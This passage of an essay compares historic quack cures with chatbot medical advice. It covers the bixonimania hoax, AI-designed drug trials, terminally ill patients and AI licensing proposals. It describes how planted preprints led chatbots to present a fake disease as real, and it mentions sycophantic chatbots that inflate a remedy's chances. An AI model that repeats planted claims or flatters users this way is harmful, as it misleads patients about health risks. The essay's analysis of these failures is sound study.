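Thousands of doctors endorsed calomel, but a chatbot can pick up a false claim from very few sources. A Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on computer screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

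The team left plenty of clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. The funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*.

By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might indicate it. Some of these answers were replies to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention the disease.

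These examples don't show how often chatbots made the mistake, and the systems have changed a lot since 2024. Some of the chatbots may also have found the preprints through web searches rather than in training. Bixonimania was an unusually easy claim to plant because the word was new and no other text contradicted it. A false claim about aspirin would appear alongside a century of other writing about the drug. The experiment is therefore most relevant to new supplements and obscure treatments, for which the seller may have written most of the available text.

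Some scientists fell for the hoax too and cited the preprints in their own papers. In March 2026 a journal withdrew a study of dark skin around the eyes by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (*Retraction*, 2026) because three of its references were irrelevant and one was to "a fictitious disease". The disease was probably bixonimania, although its name doesn't appear in the notice. The authors disagreed with the decision.

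A citation like this could make the next model more likely to treat the disease as real, just as one doctor's endorsement of Swaim's Panacea encouraged others. For the same reason, asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. As Levine and colleagues note, modern models are closely related because they all learned, directly or indirectly, from the web. Three chatbots that agree about a remedy may all be relying on the same few pages.

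### What has changed since calomel

The comparison with calomel is weak for well-studied drugs. The most important difference is that modern training text contains the results of many thousands of controlled trials, which no medical book of 1830 could offer. A model that recommends a common blood pressure drug repeats a conclusion that researchers have tested on large numbers of patients.

The difference matters less where trials are scarce. American companies can sell most supplements without running a trial, and nutrition was among the chatbots' weakest subjects in the BMJ Open audit. Good evidence in the training text also doesn't always reach the user. A man ate bromide in place of salt after consulting ChatGPT, though doctors had known for about a century that bromide could cause psychosis.

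Companies can also correct a model much faster than doctors gave up calomel, which remained a legal laxative in the United States until 1991. A correction to a chatbot reaches all its users at once, but so does a new fault, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery. People could see the flattery in the answers, but they would be much slower to notice that a chatbot's advice was damaging their kidneys over ten years, and the company can't correct that harm until someone connects it with the chatbot.

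Benjamin Rush regretted that he could not list the patients he believed he had saved. Chatbots, however, leave a written record of their advice, so a company could in principle find everyone to whom its chatbot had recommended a particular remedy. It would still have to ask them whether they took it and what happened afterwards.

A capable model can also reason about how a treatment works, which could have raised useful suspicions about calomel and radium. If someone showed it Rush's claims about salivation, it might well point out that patients who died early never had time to salivate. It could infer from radium's chemical similarity to calcium that radium would settle in bone.

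Earlier physicians and scientists also reasoned about mechanisms, and both John Warren's theory of mercury and Bertram Boltwood's theory of radioactivity were wrong. A modern model is trained on much more chemistry than either man knew, so its explanations will more often be right. But no amount of reasoning could determine from Rush's notes how many of his patients would have lived without calomel.

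Regulators have probably approved most of the medicines that chatbots suggest. This makes them much safer than Radithor, as long as people use them as they were used in trials. Radium-223 and abiraterone, for example, are both approved for prostate cancer, but men who took them together had more fractures. If a chatbot recommends a new combination or a schedule for stopping a medicine, its advice may be untested even though every drug involved has passed a trial.

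Another difference is that William Bailey made money from every bottle of Radithor, while a chatbot company may earn nothing when a user buys a remedy. The company still has an interest in pleasing its users, because people tend to return to a product whose answers they like. Sellers of remedies can also influence a chatbot's answers, as some clinics seem to have done by writing web pages about stem cells.

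Untested remedies would still be a risk if nobody profited from them. Most doctors who prescribed calomel believed in it, and the American Medical Association accepted radium devices while trying to protect patients from fraud. They made these mistakes because nobody had compared treated patients with untreated ones for long enough. A chatbot with no financial motive can likewise repeat an untested claim.

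### A drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how researchers used AI to choose a target, the enzyme TNIK, which helps drive scarring, and then to design a drug that blocks it. They chose a candidate drug about 18 months after finding the target.

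The researchers then tested the drug like any other, in animals and in a randomised, placebo-controlled trial with 78 healthy people. In the next trial, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks while continuing their usual treatment. The main aim was to check safety. Uncommon side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

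*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports the most encouraging result. Lung capacity, measured as the air a person can force out after a full breath, rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Without the placebo group, doctors could not have known whether 12 weeks of closer medical attention explained the rise.

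This trial was still small, with about 18 people in each group. Lung capacity is only a surrogate sign until someone shows that patients live longer or feel better. Around 53 people took the drug, so if it seriously harmed 1 user in 50, there was about a one-in-three chance that nobody in the trial would be seriously harmed. Twelve weeks was also much too short to detect a slow poison. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company behind the drug, announced in September that the first patient had received it in a phase 3 trial, the kind of larger test that regulators usually expect before approving a drug.

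Insilico Medicine itself separates proposing a drug from testing it. Its *AI Meets IPF* says that AI has cut the company's average time to choose a drug candidate to 13 months, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. It adds that such advances don't matter if trials don't show the drugs to be safe and effective.

AI could also make trials faster, for instance by helping researchers find suitable patients. But if a drug causes tumours that take five years to appear, a trial must still run that long to detect them, however quickly a computer designed the drug. Someone who orders a product the same night a chatbot suggests it has skipped all of these tests.

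### Patients who cannot wait

Some people will die before a trial can help them. Suppose a woman has about six months to live, no treatment has worked, and a chatbot suggests an unproven drug. She would not live long enough to develop a cancer that the drug might cause in ten years, or to benefit from a trial that reports in four. She would bear most of the risk herself. She may also value a small chance of a longer life more than her doctor does, and the chatbot may have found a relevant paper that her doctor has not had time to read.

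This is a serious argument, and it removes much of the objection based on slow harms, but the danger of quick harms remains. Whether the risk is worth taking depends mainly on how likely the drug is to work.

Suppose the drug has a 5 per cent chance of giving her two more years and a 20 per cent chance of shortening her life by three months. On average, she would gain 1.2 months and lose 0.6, so taking it looks reasonable. If the chance of benefit is only 1 per cent, the average gain falls to about a quarter of a month, less than half the average loss. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and those drugs have already passed laboratory and animal tests. For a treatment that a chatbot has only just suggested, 1 per cent is often likely to be the more realistic figure.

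A patient might reasonably give up three poor months of life for any chance of seeing a grandchild born, so average outcomes alone can't determine whether she should try a remedy. But she needs an honest estimate of that chance to decide, and a chatbot that tends to please its users may give her one that is too high.

A patient who tries an untested remedy as a last resort has to be right that nothing else works. Banbar, a useless diabetes remedy, was most dangerous to people who took it instead of insulin. A chatbot could cause similar harm by telling a frightened patient that her doctors have run out of options when they have not. Before she acts on its advice, a doctor should confirm the diagnosis and check whether the drug interacts with her other medicines.

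In the United States, the Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with life-threatening diseases ask a company for a drug that has completed its first human trial, if they have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial. A substance not yet tested in people would not qualify.

When a trial is open, joining it is usually better than taking the drug outside one. In the 12-week trial of rentosertib, for example, about three-quarters of the patients received the drug. A trial like this gives a patient a good chance of getting the treatment under supervision, and later patients learn whether it worked.

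A short life expectancy is therefore a reason to let some patients take a risk, provided they understand it. It isn't evidence that the drug is safe, and the argument doesn't apply to healthy people.

### AI as the untested product

Some writers apply the comparison to AI itself. In the 2026 essay *Computational Quackery*, the blogger arendt likens the rush to use language models for every task to the radium craze. The blogger argues that companies are adopting the technology with no idea of its long-term effects, under pressure from heavy marketing and low introductory prices. The blogger accepts that language models will have some good uses, as radiation did, and calls for regulation.

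People who rely on language models to write legal briefs or diagnose illnesses may gradually lose the skills they would need to notice that the results are getting worse. Bailey's customers faced a similar problem, since his booklet recommended Radithor for some of the symptoms of radium poisoning.

The essay has much less evidence that this is already happening. It cites articles about poor AI-written work spreading through companies, and treats words such as "decay" and "crumble" in them as a sign of strong similarities with radium. Those words are metaphors when applied to a company, but Martland could measure the radiation from a dial painter's jaw. Researchers could test the claim about lost skills by comparing similar workers with and without AI, and the results might differ by skill. Language models also do a great deal of useful work, whereas nobody showed that Radithor helped anyone.

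arendt also repeats Popular Science's inflated figure for the amount of Radithor that Byers drank. People can inherit a mistake from a text as easily as a language model can.

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal to license AI models, opens with the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 and discusses how to stop a dangerous AI model before release. A company would need a regulator's permission before training any model that used more than a set amount of computing. The company and the regulator would then agree on safety requirements and a test for each, and the company could release the model only if it passed the tests. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after release and could order a recall.

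The proposal mainly addresses large dangers, such as biological weapons, theft of an AI model by a foreign state and loss of human control, rather than bad medical advice. It bases most of its procedure on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs, and also draws on drug approval.

The principle behind the 1938 drug law, that a seller should produce evidence that a product is safe before selling it, applies well to AI. Companies know much more about their models than the public does, and a licensing rule would give them a reason to share that knowledge.

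The tests are much harder to transfer to chatbots. A drug trial can give a clear answer because the drug has a fixed composition and a stated use. A general chatbot has even more uses than a cure-all, because it answers questions about cooking, tax and grief as well as every disease. Nobody could run a separate trial for everything people ask it, and *Certified Safe* accepts that regulators don't yet know how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable tests for them.

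Models also change too quickly for a trial to stay useful for long. Calomel is the same compound now as in 1793, so a good trial of it from any year would still be useful. Bean and colleagues tested how people used models from 2024 and published their results in 2026, the year OpenAI retired one of those models. A regulator could require a new trial for every version, but this would delay fixes as well as new faults.

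A limit based on computing power is also a poor guide to the danger of medical advice. It would exempt small models, which can give worse advice than large ones. In the study of revised guidelines, a small Llama model gave clinically correct answers 74 per cent of the time, compared with almost 92 per cent for the best model. Small models are becoming more capable, too. *Certified Safe* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters.

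Drug regulators can usually wait until a company wants to sell a drug, because a drug kept in the laboratory doesn't harm anyone outside it. An AI model can do harm before release if its developers misuse it or someone steals a copy, so the proposal asks for approval before training as well as before release. Volunteers in a drug trial also accept most of the risk themselves, whereas an AI model that helped someone make a weapon would endanger people who never agreed to be part of a test.

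Recalls would also work differently. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers more quickly and completely than inspectors could collect bottles of the sulfanilamide elixir. But if the company has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back.

The comparison with drugs holds best when a company makes a specific medical claim for a specific version of its software. If a company says that one version of its chatbot can tell people whether they need an ambulance, a regulator can ask the company to test that version on real users against a control group. The test would still need enough people to reveal rare mistakes, and it would not cover other questions the same users might ask, such as which supplement to take.
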